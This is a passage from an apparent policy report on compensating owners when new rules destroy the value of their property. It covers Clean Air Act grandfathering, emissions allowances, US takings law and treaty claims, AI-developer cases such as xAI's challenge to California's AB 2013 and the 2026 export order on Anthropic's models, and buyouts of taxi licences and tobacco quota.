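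Neglect may take more than five years to show up in a plant's fuel use, and Bushnell and Wolfram note that owners may have caught up on investment once the government relaxed the rules. Still, the industry had predicted serious damage, and these data show no sign of it. The draft's evidence on whether the exemption prolonged the lives of plants is less clear. Plants in counties with dirty air, where rules for new plants were strictest, were more likely to close. This tendency was weaker in states where many other counties were also strictly regulated, so that a replacement would be expensive almost anywhere. That is consistent with the exemption keeping plants open longer, but Bialek-Gregory and colleagues offer much more direct evidence.

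The exemption also gave owners a reason to lobby. In 2003, after heavy lobbying, the EPA issued a rule that treated repairs and replacements as routine if they cost no more in a year than 20 per cent of the plant's capital cost, a limit very few projects would have exceeded. A federal court struck the rule down in 2006. This is a fairly clear case of entrenchment, because companies used their political influence to widen a concession that Congress had expected to lapse.

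### Did Congress need the exemption to pass the law?

In their book *Struggling for Air*, Richard Revesz and Jack Lienke of New York University call the exemption for existing plants the tragic flaw of the Clean Air Act. In a debate published as *Grandfathering Coal* (Revesz, Bumpers and colleagues, 2016), Revesz said that exempting existing plants helps to win their owners' support, or at least to weaken their opposition. The Regulatory Review's *The Tragic Flaw of the Clean Air Act* describes the defence that grandfathering is a political evil without which good laws would not pass.

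William Bumpers, a lawyer for several coal plants, made that defence in the debate, arguing that Congress could never have passed a law in 1970 requiring every major source of pollution to install controls quickly. He also thought it would have been "an economically idiotic thing to do", since many plants were not causing unsafe air.

Leon Billings and Thomas Jorling, who helped draft the 1970 law as Senate staff members, disputed the book's account in an open letter in September 2016. Billings had told Revesz in an interview that Congress did not see itself as letting old plants escape regulation, because it expected the national air-quality standards to cover them. These standards limit how much of a pollutant the air may contain, and each state has to control its polluters, old and new, to meet them.

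*Struggling for Context* (Oren 2016), a response by a law professor at Rutgers, gives several reasons to believe that Congress did not offer the exemption to win anyone's consent. In its report, the Senate committee called for existing polluters to meet the standard or "be closed down". Jorling told Oren that the aim was "to slay the beast" of economic and technological feasibility, meaning that companies would have to do whatever public health required. Oren argues that Congress set separate limits for new plants because it feared that industry would otherwise move from cities with dirty air to places with clean air, a concern that didn't apply to plants already standing.

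Lienke replied that the air-quality standards did not work as expected. States often failed to enforce their own limits, and when they did sue, courts gave the plants later deadlines. Some companies built very tall chimneys, which reduced pollution near the plant by sending it to another state. In 2010 about 40 per cent of Americans still lived in areas that breached at least one standard.

Billings may well be right about what Congress intended in 1970, and Lienke about what happened afterwards. But if Billings and Oren are right, the 1970 law is poor evidence that a government has to exempt existing plants to pass a strict rule. The Clean Water Act, which Congress passed two years later, supports the same conclusion, because it set federal limits for existing polluters, although milder ones than for new polluters. Congress's decision in 1977 to leave old plants out of the scrubber requirement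 looks more like a concession, because Congress knew by then that progress on air quality had been disappointing.

### Free allowances that survive the plant

Congress treated old power stations differently in 1990, when it created the acid rain programme. The programme capped total sulphur dioxide emissions and required each plant to hold a tradable allowance for every ton it emitted. Existing plants received some allowances free, based on how much fuel they had burned between 1985 and 1987. Owners kept receiving them even after a plant closed, so Bialek and colleagues think the free allocation probably did not affect decisions to run or retire a boiler.

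The plant from the earlier example shows why. Suppose the old plant needs allowances worth 10 for each unit of electricity, the new plant with controls needs none, and the owner gets enough free allowances to cover the old plant's output. If the owner closes the old plant and keeps the allowances, it can sell them for 10, which reduces the new plant's cost from 33 to 23. Running the old plant costs 30, so the new plant is cheaper by 7, just as it would be if the rule applied to everyone and the government gave away no allowances. If the owner loses the allowances on closing the old plant, the comparison is again 30 against 33, and the old plant stays open.

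Stavins writes that an ordinary exemption gives an old machine "a value that cannot be transferred", so the owner benefits only by keeping the machine running. An allowance that the owner keeps after shutting the machine down provides compensation without that condition.

Workers at the plant may prefer the ordinary exemption, which protects their jobs for as long as the plant stays open. An allowance that the owner can sell after closing the plant does nothing for them, so a government that makes the owner's compensation transferable will often need a separate programme for workers.

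The acid rain programme kept the older exemption, so new coal plants still needed scrubbers. Bushnell and Wolfram expected the trading system to reduce the bias towards old plants, since every plant now faced a price for each ton it emitted. But Bialek-Gregory and colleagues found that the exemption still had strong effects despite many later and stricter policies.

The European Union (EU) gave away allowances on a larger scale. Its emissions trading system, which began in 2005, covers carbon dioxide from power stations and factories. National governments gave companies nearly all the allowances free until 2012. Most governments cancelled a plant's allocation when it closed, though some let the owner move it to a replacement. Cancellation gives the owner a reason to keep an old plant open, though it seems sensible because few voters want to reward a company for shutting a factory.

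Free allowances brought European power companies large windfall profits. When a plant generates a unit of electricity, it uses up allowances that the owner could have sold for 10. The owner of the old plant will therefore want at least 40 for that unit instead of 30, even though it paid nothing for the allowances. If that plant sets the market price, customers pay 10 more and the company keeps the extra 10. In many US states, regulators based electricity prices on companies' actual costs, which limited such profits.

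Compensating these companies would have taken far fewer free allowances. If allowances cost 10 per unit of electricity and the price of electricity rises by 8, a company that buys all its allowances loses 2 on each unit. Free allowances for a fifth of its emissions would cover that loss. If it gets all of them free, it makes an extra profit of 8 on each unit.

The free allowances were hard to withdraw, especially from manufacturers. Most EU power companies have had to buy their allowances since 2013, with exceptions for some of the poorer member states. These companies had been widely criticized for their windfall profits, and they faced little competition from outside the EU. Manufacturers kept many of their free allowances by arguing that production would otherwise move to countries with no carbon price. In 2023 the EU adopted a law to phase out free allowances for steel, cement and several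 other industries between 2026 and 2034, while introducing a charge on imports. On that schedule, some industries will have received free allowances for almost 30 years.

As a useful precaution, the US law of 1990 stated that an allowance was not a property right, so a later Congress could withdraw allowances without compensating their holders.

### How to make an exemption fade

**An end date** can change what owners do long before it arrives. Suppose the old plant needs a refurbishment to keep running, at a cost of 12 per unit of yearly output. With the exemption, running the plant costs 3 less per unit each year than replacing it. Ignoring interest, the refurbishment pays for itself only if the exemption lasts more than four years. If the exemption will end after three, the owner saves money by replacing the plant now.

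The owner has to believe the date, however. If there is an even chance that the legislature will extend the exemption by another three years, the expected saving is

3 × 3 + 0.5 × 3 × 3 = 13.5,

and the refurbishment looks worthwhile. Once the owner has paid for it, it has more reason to lobby for the extension. It probably helps if the full standard takes effect automatically on the date, so that the legislature would have to vote to stop it.

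In a Power Magazine commentary, Revesz and Lienke (2016) accept that old plants may deserve some relief, because adding controls to them costs more. They ask legislators to think carefully about how far it should extend and how long it should last. Bialek and colleagues likewise warn against exemptions without well-designed end dates, especially for long-lived assets.

**A clear trigger** is one that an inspector can check without much argument, such as the age of a boiler. "Major modification" was unclear, and it penalised some improvements. In 2000 Detroit Edison proposed to replace failing turbine blades with a design that would use less fuel. An EPA official ruled that this would count as a major modification, and the company eventually agreed not to run the plant more than it had before the work. Investigations of 275 boilers between 1999 and 2015 did lead to settlements that ended their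 exemptions, according to research cited by Bialek and colleagues. But the first settlement came more than 20 years after the 1977 law.

Ending an exemption when a plant reaches a set age avoids penalising improvements, because upgrading the plant doesn't change the end date. An age limit would be harder to apply to software, which companies change all the time. The EU's AI Act instead ends its exemption for many existing systems when their design changes significantly.

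**A milder standard for old plants** is often enough to remove the bias. In the example, a standard that cost the old plant 4, rather than the full 10, would raise its total to 34, and the new plant would be cheaper at 33. Even a standard that cost 2 would make the old plant somewhat cleaner while it stayed open. Bialek and colleagues found that the federal exemption had less effect where state rules already limited what old boilers could emit.

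A government can also reward companies for moving early. Stavins writes that the 1990 amendments offered a looser nitrogen oxide standard to plants that adopted controls ahead of time, which encouraged them to invest sooner.

**Transferable value** works best when the rule is set in units that companies can trade, such as tons of sulphur dioxide. It suits safety rules much less well. If the owner of a small warehouse could sell its exemption from a fire code to a hotel, far more people would be in danger. The government can instead pay the owner a fixed sum, whether or not the building stays in use, but then the cost appears in the budget and somebody has to decide what the exemption was worth.

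## Paying owners when a rule destroys the value of property

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires a government that takes private property for public use to pay the owner "just compensation", which usually means the market price. Owners with this right don't need votes or lobbyists to get paid. But courts seldom treat a regulation as a taking, so most owners who lose money because of a new rule have no right to compensation.

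### When US law requires payment

Courts nearly always require payment when a government seizes property or permanently occupies it, no matter how small the part it takes. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982), the Supreme Court ruled that New York had taken a landlord's property by making her accept cable-television equipment on her roof.

Senator Bernie Sanders has made a much larger proposal for AI, under which the federal government would take half the stock of the major AI companies through what he calls a one-time 50 per cent tax. His reason is that the companies built their models on humanity's collective knowledge. *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, argues that this would be a taking whatever Sanders calls it, since stock is private property and he wants control of the companies as well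 as revenue. The post accepts that the line between a tax and a taking can be fuzzy. An ordinary tax on the companies' profits would not require compensation.

A rule can also be a taking if the owner keeps the property but loses all economically beneficial use of it. David Lucas paid $975,000 in 1986 for two beachfront lots in South Carolina, and two years later the state barred him from building houses on them. The Supreme Court held in 1992 that the state had to pay him unless its older property and nuisance law already prohibited the houses.

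Few rules destroy all of a property's value. For the rest, courts use a balancing test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). The owner of Grand Central Terminal wanted to build an office tower on top of the station, and the city refused because the building was a protected landmark. As Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, explains, courts weigh three factors:

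- how much economic value the owner loses
- whether the rule interferes with reasonable expectations on which the owner based an investment
- the "character" of the government's action, which roughly means how closely it resembles an ordinary seizure, though Musser calls its meaning "often mysterious"

The city won. The owner could keep running the station as before and transfer some of its unused building rights to nearby sites, much as power companies could later sell the pollution allowances of a plant they had closed.

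A worker whose employer replaces her with AI has no claim under any of these tests, because no government act caused her loss and the job was not her property.

### The cost of paying and the cost of refusing

In 1967 Frank Michelman, a Harvard law professor, proposed a way to decide when a government should pay. Let E be the net gain from a measure, counting the owners' losses but ignoring compensation. Paying creates settlement costs, S, which are the time and money needed to identify the losers, value their losses and deal with everyone who has a similar claim. Refusing to pay creates demoralisation costs, D, which include the distress of the losers and their sympathisers, and the production lost when these people, and others who fear they may be next, invest or work less.

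The calculation leaves out the compensation itself because it only transfers money from taxpayers to owners. The measure is worth E − S if the government pays and E − D if it refuses. The government should choose the option with the larger value, and drop the measure if both values are negative.

Suppose a new road is worth 50 and requires demolishing one family's house. The house is easy to value, so S is 2, but leaving the family with nothing would alarm every homeowner, so D is 20. The government should pay. Now suppose a zoning change is also worth 50 and slightly lowers the value of ten thousand plots. Valuing them all would cost 40, so S is 40, but most owners would barely mind the loss, so D is 5. The government should not pay.

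Demoralisation costs are likely to be high when a government singles out a few people for a heavy loss. They are lower when many people share the burden and can expect to gain from similar measures later. But nobody can measure these costs directly, and they depend partly on what governments usually do. Kaplow (2003), in *Transition Policy*, doubts that people would feel so strongly about uncompensated losses if governments had never paid and private insurance had developed instead.

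### How full compensation encourages bad investments

Lawrence Blume, Daniel Rubinfeld and Perry Shapiro raised a different objection in 1984. An owner who is sure of full compensation has no reason to consider whether the government will soon need the land.

Suppose an investment costs 10 and will yield 15, but there is a 40 per cent chance that a rule will make it worthless. The expected yield is

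0.6 × 15 = 9,

which is less than the cost, so nobody should make the investment. But an owner who is sure to receive 15 in compensation gets 15 with or without the rule, and makes a profit of 5. Taxpayers can expect to pay 0.4 × 15 = 6. Together, the owner and the taxpayers lose 1 on average. This is moral hazard in its simplest form.

Paying less than the full value may not solve the problem. If the government refunds only the cost of 10, the owner expects 9 + 0.4 × 10 = 13 and still invests. The owner would choose not to invest only if the payment were below 2.5.

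Private insurance would not have this effect. An insurer that covered the full 15 would have to charge at least 6, so the owner would expect to lose 1 and would not invest. Kaplow compares a change in the law to a flood. People build less on a flood plain if they bear the losses themselves or pay a premium that reflects the danger, and they build too much if they expect the government to cover their losses. He reasons that investors should likewise allow for the chance that a regulator will find their product harmful.

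A fixed payment avoids the distortion. Suppose the government promises a landowner 5 if it imposes the rule, whether or not she has built anything. The promise is worth 2 to her on average either way, so building still leaves her 1 worse off than not building. But the sum is hard to choose. If officials base it on what similar owners have invested, every owner has an incentive to push it up.

If a government is going to give relief anyway, Kaplow generally prefers cash to an exemption of equal value. When a government bans a dangerous product and pays the manufacturers, production stops. An exemption lets existing manufacturers keep making it, and delaying the ban lets new ones start too.

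### Governments that do not have to pay

The usual reply is that governments will destroy property too often if they don't have to compensate the owners. If a rule is worth 8 to the public but destroys an investment worth 15, a government that ignores the owner's loss will adopt it. It would probably reconsider if it had to pay the owner 15.

Kaplow answers that a government does not receive the benefits of its rules either. A rule that produces health benefits worth 20 and costs owners 15 is worth adopting, but an agency that had to pay the 15 from its budget would get no matching revenue and might drop the rule. Owners with large losses also tend to organise, so politicians may already give them too much weight. He cites one piece of evidence that having to pay does restrain governments. In a 1979 study, Joseph Cordes and Burton Weisbrod found that federal highway money tended to shift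 towards states that had to pay less compensation.

Compensation can also make a government more active, by weakening opposition to its reforms. Kaplow warns that payments can buy off opposition to bad reforms as well as good ones, especially if only influential losers get them. He also cautions that an industry that expects payment when it loses a privilege has more reason to lobby for the privilege in the first place. A taxi company will spend more to keep competitors out if it knows that the city will later buy back its licences.

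The danger that a government will abuse its power is a better argument for a constitutional right to payment. An official can ruin a political opponent with a rule that applies only to the opponent's company, and having to pay makes this harder. Kaplow also warns against a surprise seizure of capital. In theory, it would do no economic damage if investors believed the government would never do it again, but time inconsistency gives them good reason to doubt that. A one-time seizure of AI companies' stock would have the same problem, and it might also worry investors in other industries.

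Some owners also need compensation because they cannot insure against a change in the law. Few insurers offer such cover, partly because one new rule can hit all their customers at once. The lack of insurance matters a great deal to a family with most of its wealth in one house. Kaplow stresses that it matters much less to a large company, whose shareholders can spread their money across many companies. Most shareholders in AI developers can protect themselves this way, but founders and employees who hold much of their wealth in one company's stock are more exposed.

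### Claims by foreign investors

Foreign companies can often seek compensation under investment treaties as well. Well over two thousand of these treaties protect foreign investors against expropriation and unfair treatment, and many let them take a government to international arbitration. Arbitrators may consider what the government led the investor to expect, so these claims can succeed where a US takings claim would fail. A company generally cannot use such a treaty against its own government.

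Germany's nuclear phase-out produced one of the largest claims. In late 2010 Germany extended the lives of its nuclear plants, but after the Fukushima accident in March 2011 it ordered them all to close by 2022. Vattenfall, Sweden's state-owned energy company, began treaty arbitration in 2012, seeking about €4.7 billion. It also joined German companies in suing in German courts. In 2016 Germany's constitutional court upheld the phase-out but ruled that the companies were owed some compensation for electricity they had a right to generate and no longer could, and for investments they had made during the few months when the extension was in force. In 2021 Germany settled with four companies for about €2.4 billion. Vattenfall got roughly €1.4 billion of this and dropped the arbitration. The treaty claim may have increased its share, but the German companies were paid without one, so domestic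 law clearly accounted for much of the compensation.

Owners of Dutch coal plants did far worse. In 2019 the Netherlands passed a law to end coal power by 2030, and in 2021 the German company RWE sought about €1.4 billion in arbitration for a plant that had opened six years before. In 2022 a court in The Hague rejected parallel claims by RWE and another German company, Uniper. It found that the companies could have foreseen government action on carbon emissions and that the law gave them time to adapt. Uniper dropped its arbitration as a condition of a rescue by the German government, and RWE ended its own in 2023 after a German court ruled against it.

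Compensating one group can lead another to claim the same treatment. Westmoreland, an American company that mined coal for Alberta's power plants, claimed that Canada had breached the North American Free Trade Agreement because the province compensated the power companies but gave the mine owner nothing. One tribunal dismissed the claim for lack of jurisdiction in 2022, and another rejected it on the merits in 2024.

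The threat of such claims has delayed regulation in at least one case. New Zealand decided in 2013 to require plain tobacco packaging, but waited while Philip Morris pursued a treaty claim against Australia over the same policy. Arbitrators dismissed that claim in December 2015, and New Zealand's rule took effect in 2018. In 2017 France weakened a plan to end oil drilling after the Canadian company Vermilion warned that the plan would breach a treaty, but French law also protects property, so the treaty may not have been decisive. Germany and the Netherlands went ahead despite the risk. These cases show that the threat of claims sometimes deters governments, but we can't tell how often, because nobody can count the rules that ministries abandoned before publishing them.

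### Making AI developers reveal trade secrets

AI developers are more likely than most companies to bring takings claims over disclosure because they depend heavily on secrecy. Musser explains that US copyright law requires a human author, so it doesn't protect a model's weights, the numbers that a computer sets during training. Patents cover few of the important improvements, such as better data and technical know-how. Trade secret law covers both the weights and these improvements, but only until the public learns them. Even limited disclosures can help a rival imitate a model or help an attacker plant harmful data where a developer will collect it.

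The Supreme Court decided in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that a trade secret can be property under the Fifth Amendment. Monsanto had given the EPA data about its pesticides to register them, and the agency used the data when it considered rivals' applications. Between 1972 and 1978 the law had guaranteed applicants secrecy, so using data from those years could be a taking. The government owed nothing for data that Monsanto submitted without that guarantee, because the company knew the terms and chose to apply.

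Companies won a stronger ruling in 2002, in *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, when a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts requirement that tobacco companies reveal the ingredients of their products. One of the two judges in the majority thought that publication destroyed the whole value of a secret, while the other applied the total-loss rule only to land but found a taking under the Penn Central factors. Musser knows of no other case in which a court has struck down an entire statute for taking trade secrets, and considers the law unpredictable.

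Elon Musk's company xAI has brought this kind of claim against an AI law, California's AB 2013. The law, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data covering twelve topics, including the sources of the data and whether it contains copyrighted material. xAI sued on 29 December 2025. The next day it published a summary that it said revealed no trade secrets, but it argued that full compliance would require it to disclose more.

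In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law. According to *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (PPC Land, 2026), he accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found xAI's complaint too abstract, because it did not allege that xAI's datasets were unique or that the company had a distinctive way of cleaning them. xAI appealed, arguing that rivals could learn what to collect from even a partial account of its sources. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later.

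xAI's strongest argument is that the law covers models released since 2022, two years before California passed it. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, notes that this could help xAI because courts consider what a company could reasonably expect when it developed the information. But OpenAI and Anthropic have published general summaries of their training data without suing. If California accepts those summaries, xAI will struggle to show that the law destroys anything valuable.

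Legislators can reduce the risk considerably. A regulator that needs a trade secret can receive it in confidence, which preserves most of its value. California's SB 53, which covers the safety of the most advanced models, lets developers redact trade secrets from the reports they publish, although this makes the reports less useful. Musser suggests that a law should avoid promising secrecy if the government may later want to publish the information. Some scholars think a takings claim would fail without such a promise, while others think a government cannot make a company give up its property rights as a condition of a licence.

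Musser also recommends a procedure for claiming compensation. The Massachusetts law had none, which contributed to its defeat. The pesticide law sent disputes over value to arbitration. With such a procedure, a developer with a good claim could get paid while the disclosure rule stayed in force for everyone.

### Limits on training and release

If the government barred a model from release, its owner would have a harder case for compensation. The closest precedent may be *Allied-General Nuclear Services v. United States*, which concerned a plant at Barnwell, South Carolina, designed to extract plutonium and uranium from used reactor fuel. The owners sought $500 million because the plant never got a licence to operate.

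The Justice Department's brief in the case, *Allied-General Nuclear Services, et al., Petitioners v. United States of America* (1988), describes how the loss came about. Construction began in 1971, with encouragement from federal officials. Later that year regulators let it continue during an environmental review, but told the owners they were proceeding "at their own risk". By 1977 President Carter was worried that recycled plutonium would help other countries build nuclear weapons, and regulators halted licensing.

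The courts refused compensation. Since 1954, federal law had required an operating licence and barred regulators from granting one that would endanger national security, so the owners had built the plant knowing that they might never use it. The encouragement did not help their claim, because nobody had promised a licence. The appeals court also held that no one has a right to use property in a way that endangers public safety.

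An AI company that builds a huge data centre with a president's blessing is in much the same position, except that the nuclear company knew from the start that it needed a licence. No comparable US law has required a licence to train or sell an AI model, so a developer could more reasonably say that it had expected to be free to do so. That would help with the Penn Central factor on expectations, but it would not answer the public safety argument, which courts have accepted since at least 1887, when the Supreme Court let Kansas close its breweries without paying for them.

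The developer would also find it hard to prove a total loss. It could run older models on the same chips, rent the chips out, or release the new model after fixing whatever worried the regulator. A cap on future training would affect the developer's existing property even less, since most of the loss would be profit it had hoped to make.

If the government ordered a developer to delete a model, the developer's claim would come much closer to the total-loss rule, but payment still would not be certain. In 1928 the Supreme Court let Virginia order cedar trees cut down, without paying for their value, because they carried a disease that threatened nearby apple orchards. The developer's claim would be strong if the government instead took a copy of the model for its own use.

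### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US government blocked the sale of AI models that were already on the market. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required the AI developer Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic responded by disabling its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

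Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) reports Anthropic's account that officials worried about ways to bypass the models' safety controls. Anthropic considered the weaknesses minor and common to other companies' models. The government did not publish the order. Its most likely legal basis was a 2018 export-control law, under which the department often sends private letters about sales of chips to China, though it had never sent one this broad. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that the government lifted the controls at the end of June and Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

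Anthropic could claim the income it lost over those 19 days, but precedent is against it. In *B-West Imports, Inc. v. United States* (1996), companies had permits to import Chinese weapons when President Clinton banned the trade in 1994. The government revoked the permits, and the Federal Circuit found no taking. It relied on an 1870 decision in which the Supreme Court said that a tariff, an embargo or a war can make valuable property almost worthless without giving its owner a right to payment. The Federal Circuit had already rejected a similar claim in *Mitchell Arms, Inc. v. U.S.*, where an importer lost a contract to sell assault rifles after the government revoked some of its firearm import permits and suspended others for 90 days.

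Anthropic has a better argument in one respect than the weapons importers, who worked in a trade that the government had long controlled closely, under regulations that allowed it to revoke a permit without notice. No export control applied to Anthropic's models before June 2026. The order also singled out one company, and Michelman's demoralisation costs are highest in such cases. S&P Global (2026) reports that other government agencies did not review the order beforehand, and that a senior Commerce official said the law did not require them to.

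The short duration weakens the claim. The Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that even a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, so a court would probably apply the Penn Central factors here too. If a model sells for about a year before a better one replaces it, 19 days is around 5 per cent of its commercial life. The government could also argue that its letter restricted only foreign users and that Anthropic chose to withdraw the models from everyone. Anthropic would presumably reply that it had no practical way to check each user's nationality.

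A company in this position might do better to argue that the order was illegal. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) notes that the order raised legal questions about whether the government can dictate who uses an AI system. A court that agreed could cancel such an order but would probably not award money for lost sales. A takings claim, by contrast, accepts that the government had the power to act and asks only for payment.

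### Investment made under the threat of regulation

Should a government compensate AI developers for investments they made when they could see regulation coming? US courts give less protection to investors who had warning, and the Dutch court reasoned similarly. Kaplow thinks arguments from expectations are circular, because investors will expect compensation only if governments usually pay it. He would instead compare how compensating and not compensating affect investment.

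On that basis the case for paying is weak. In the earlier example, a 40 per cent chance of a rule made the investment a bad one, but a developer that expected compensation would have made it anyway. Compensation could even give late investors a windfall. If nobody expects compensation, a buyer will pay only about 9 for the finished investment while the rule is still under discussion, and will gain about 6 if the government later pays the full 15.

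Kaplow goes further for products that were dangerous all along. He argues that if a regulator bans such a product only when it learns of the danger, the manufacturer should often have to pay for the earlier harm too. Otherwise companies have too little reason to look for dangers that the government has not yet noticed. The argument applies well to AI developers because they usually know more about their models than any regulator does.

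Refusing compensation also has a drawback, because a company may invest heavily so that a rule would destroy too much value for politicians to adopt it. If the investment in the example cut the chance of the rule from 40 to 30 per cent, its expected yield would rise from 9 to 10.5, and the company would invest even without a promise of compensation. Kaplow considers this unlikely for a single landowner, since most rules apply to whole classes of property. But there are only a handful of leading AI developers, so one company's spending could well affect which rules a legislature is willing to adopt.

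Payment is easier to justify when the government itself encouraged a particular investment. The German ruling is a good model because it protected money that companies had spent while an official extension was in force, but did not require compensation for every nuclear investment. An AI developer that built a secure facility to satisfy one federal rule, and lost it to another rule a year later, would have a similar case. Politicians' general enthusiasm for AI should not be enough, just as enthusiasm for nuclear power was not enough for the plant at Barnwell.

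A government that intends to refuse compensation should say so before companies invest, and companies have to believe it. Kaplow warns that if a government promises no relief but always provides it, people will eventually ignore the promise. If the failure of a large AI developer would hurt pension funds and the wider economy, its investors may expect a rescue whatever the law says, and invest accordingly.

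## Buying out a whole industry

An industry with no legal right to compensation may still get paid if it can block a reform. In a buyout, the government and the industry bargain over the price, which may be more or less than the industry would lose. Many buyouts end a privilege that the government created, such as a licence or a guaranteed price, and its holders have often paid for it.

### Why abolition hurts people who never gained

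Suppose a city gives away a fixed number of taxi licences and lets the holders sell them. Because taxis are scarce, each licence brings in 10,000 a year more than the same car and driver would earn in an open market. If investors want a 5 per cent return and expect the limit to last, a licence will sell for

10,000 / 0.05 = 200,000.

The first holder gets a gift worth 200,000. A driver who later buys the licence earns only an ordinary return on the money, but loses the full 200,000 if the city lifts the limit. Passengers keep paying high fares that no longer make drivers better off than anyone else, yet ending the scheme would cost the drivers dearly. Tullock (1975) named this problem in *The Transitional Gains Trap*. In New York, where most owners had bought their licences, the price reached $1.2 million, according to Troy Messenger's *The unintended consequences of Uber*.

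The price also depends on how likely reform is. If buyers see a 5 per cent chance each year that the city will lift the limit without paying them, they will offer only

10,000 / (0.05 + 0.05) = 100,000.

Compensation of 200,000 would then be a windfall. But if the city promises to pay the full market price, licences go back up to 200,000 and the buyout costs twice as much.

*Nobody wins when there are too few taxis* (Kay, 2004) argues that the harm from such licensing is irreversible. Kay thinks a gradual phase-out would not help much, because nobody wants to buy an asset that is certain to lose value. He admires a plan for Dublin that gave established operators new licences to sell to newcomers. If doubling the number of licences cut their price from 90,000 to 50,000, an operator with two would hold 100,000 worth of licences, more than before, and taxpayers would pay nothing.

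Dublin escaped the trap in a different way. Drivers who wanted licences of their own challenged the plan in court and won, and in November 2000 the Irish government opened the trade to any qualified applicant. Licences that had sold for more than £80,000 then cost £5,000, and the number of taxis in Dublin roughly tripled within two years. The government later gave between €3,000 and €15,000 to licence holders in serious hardship.

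The Australian state of Victoria included compensation in its reform. In 2017 it abolished its limit on the number of taxis and paid owners A$100,000 for their first licence and A$50,000 for each of up to three more. A levy of A$1 on every taxi and ride-hailing trip helped fund the payments. Many owners protested because licences had once sold for about A$500,000. But Uber had already destroyed much of that value, and the owners had lost much of their bargaining power as a result.

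### The tobacco quota buyout

In 1938 the US government began limiting how much tobacco farmers could sell and guaranteeing them a minimum price. A farmer needed quota, the right to sell a set number of pounds a year. *Long-Lived Tobacco Program to End* (Capehart, 2005) describes how the guarantee kept American tobacco expensive, so cigarette makers bought more from abroad and the government responded by cutting quotas. *The Post-Buyout Experience* (Dohlman, Foreman and Da Pra, 2009) reports that quotas for the two main types, burley and flue-cured, fell by about half between 1996 and 2004. Farmers then bid more to rent the remaining quota, which raised their costs further. Many growers came to support ending the programme.

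A buyout must first identify who holds the privilege. This was easy for tobacco because the government recorded who owned quota. Congress based the payments on quota owned in 2002, two years before it passed the law, so nobody could acquire more in order to get paid. *Compensation and political feasibility* (Just, Rausser and Zilberman, 1990) suggests using past behaviour in this way to limit moral hazard, but warns that people may then expect their present behaviour to affect future compensation.

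Valuing the loss was harder. Congress gave quota owners $7 a pound and active growers $3, in ten equal annual payments. Dohlman and colleagues calculate that $7 equalled 16 years' rent on flue-cured quota and 21 years' rent on burley. At 5 per cent interest, ten payments of 70 cents are worth about $5.40 up front, or roughly 12 and 16 years' rent. If owners expected the same rent forever, quota was worth 20 years' rent and Congress underpaid. But if they expected their rent to shrink by 5 per cent a year, it was worth only about 10 years' rent and Congress overpaid. The second assumption is not pessimistic, since quotas had halved in the previous eight years.

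Some bills would have combined the buyout with authority for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to regulate tobacco products. The Senate's version included this authority, but it met strong opposition in the House and the final deal left it out, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tobacco Quota Buyout Proposals in the 108th Congress* (2004). Supporters of regulation therefore lost a chance to get something in return for the buyout money, and the FDA did not get that authority until 2009.

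A levy on tobacco manufacturers and importers covered the $9.6 billion cost. Growers and quota owners who doubted that Congress would keep paying for ten years could sell their future payments to a bank for a smaller lump sum. This option handles time inconsistency well, because a bank can judge and bear the risk much better than a retired farmer can.

Finally, the government has to make it hard for the old system to return. *Tobacco Quota Buyout* (Womach 2005) explains that, from 2005, anyone could grow any amount of tobacco anywhere. The number of tobacco farms fell by more than half within a year, and by 2007 the average flue-cured grower planted 84 acres, up from 32. Farmers who had rented quota no longer had to pay for it. Many of those who stayed in business would probably lose if quotas came back, so the reform gained defenders.

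Most of the money went to people who did not grow tobacco. About 358,000 landlords qualified, compared with almost 57,000 farmers. Hired workers got nothing. Farmers in Pennsylvania and Maryland, which had stayed out of the quota system, lost money because the buyout ended payments they had been receiving under a legal settlement with the cigarette companies, and they did not qualify for the new ones.

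### Farm subsidies that Congress would not buy out, or bought and restored

Congress has had much less success with general farm subsidies. In 1949 Agriculture Secretary Charles Brannan proposed replacing price guarantees with direct payments to farmers. His plan would also have capped what each farmer could receive and made the subsidies more visible, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Farm bills and farmers*. Arel-Bundock and Pelc report that Republicans rejected the plan as too expensive and still hoped to abolish the guarantees for less money.

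In 1985 two senators, Rudy Boschwitz and David Boren, proposed to replace all crop support with payments that would shrink to nothing over six years. The Congressional Budget Office put the cost at $51 billion for the first three years, an average of $17 billion a year, and Republicans again found this too expensive. Crop prices then fell, and the existing programme cost $25.8 billion in a single year. Legislators had compared the buyout with what they hoped the existing programme would cost, but they should have allowed for a fall in prices.

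But a buyout in 1985 might not have saved that money, because Congress tried something similar in 1996 and then reversed much of it. The new law gave growers of wheat, corn, rice, cotton and some other crops fixed payments, regardless of what they planted or the market price. The Congressional Research Service's *Farm Economic Relief and Policy Issues in the 106th Congress* puts the planned total at about $36 billion over seven years. Prices were high at the time, so farmers did well out of the change. The Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, estimates in its *Cato Handbook for Congress* (2001) that they got about $11 billion more for the 1996 and 1997 crops than the old programme would have paid.

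When prices fell in 1998, farmers asked for help and Congress gave it. *Farm Policy Reform in the United States* (Orden 2007) describes how emergency aid roughly doubled the fixed payments from 1999 to 2001. A 2002 law made extra payments at times of low prices permanent again and kept the fixed payments too. Farmers retained their freedom to choose crops, so part of the reform survived. But the fixed payments had become another entrenched subsidy, and when they came under scrutiny in 2007, the recipients defended them.

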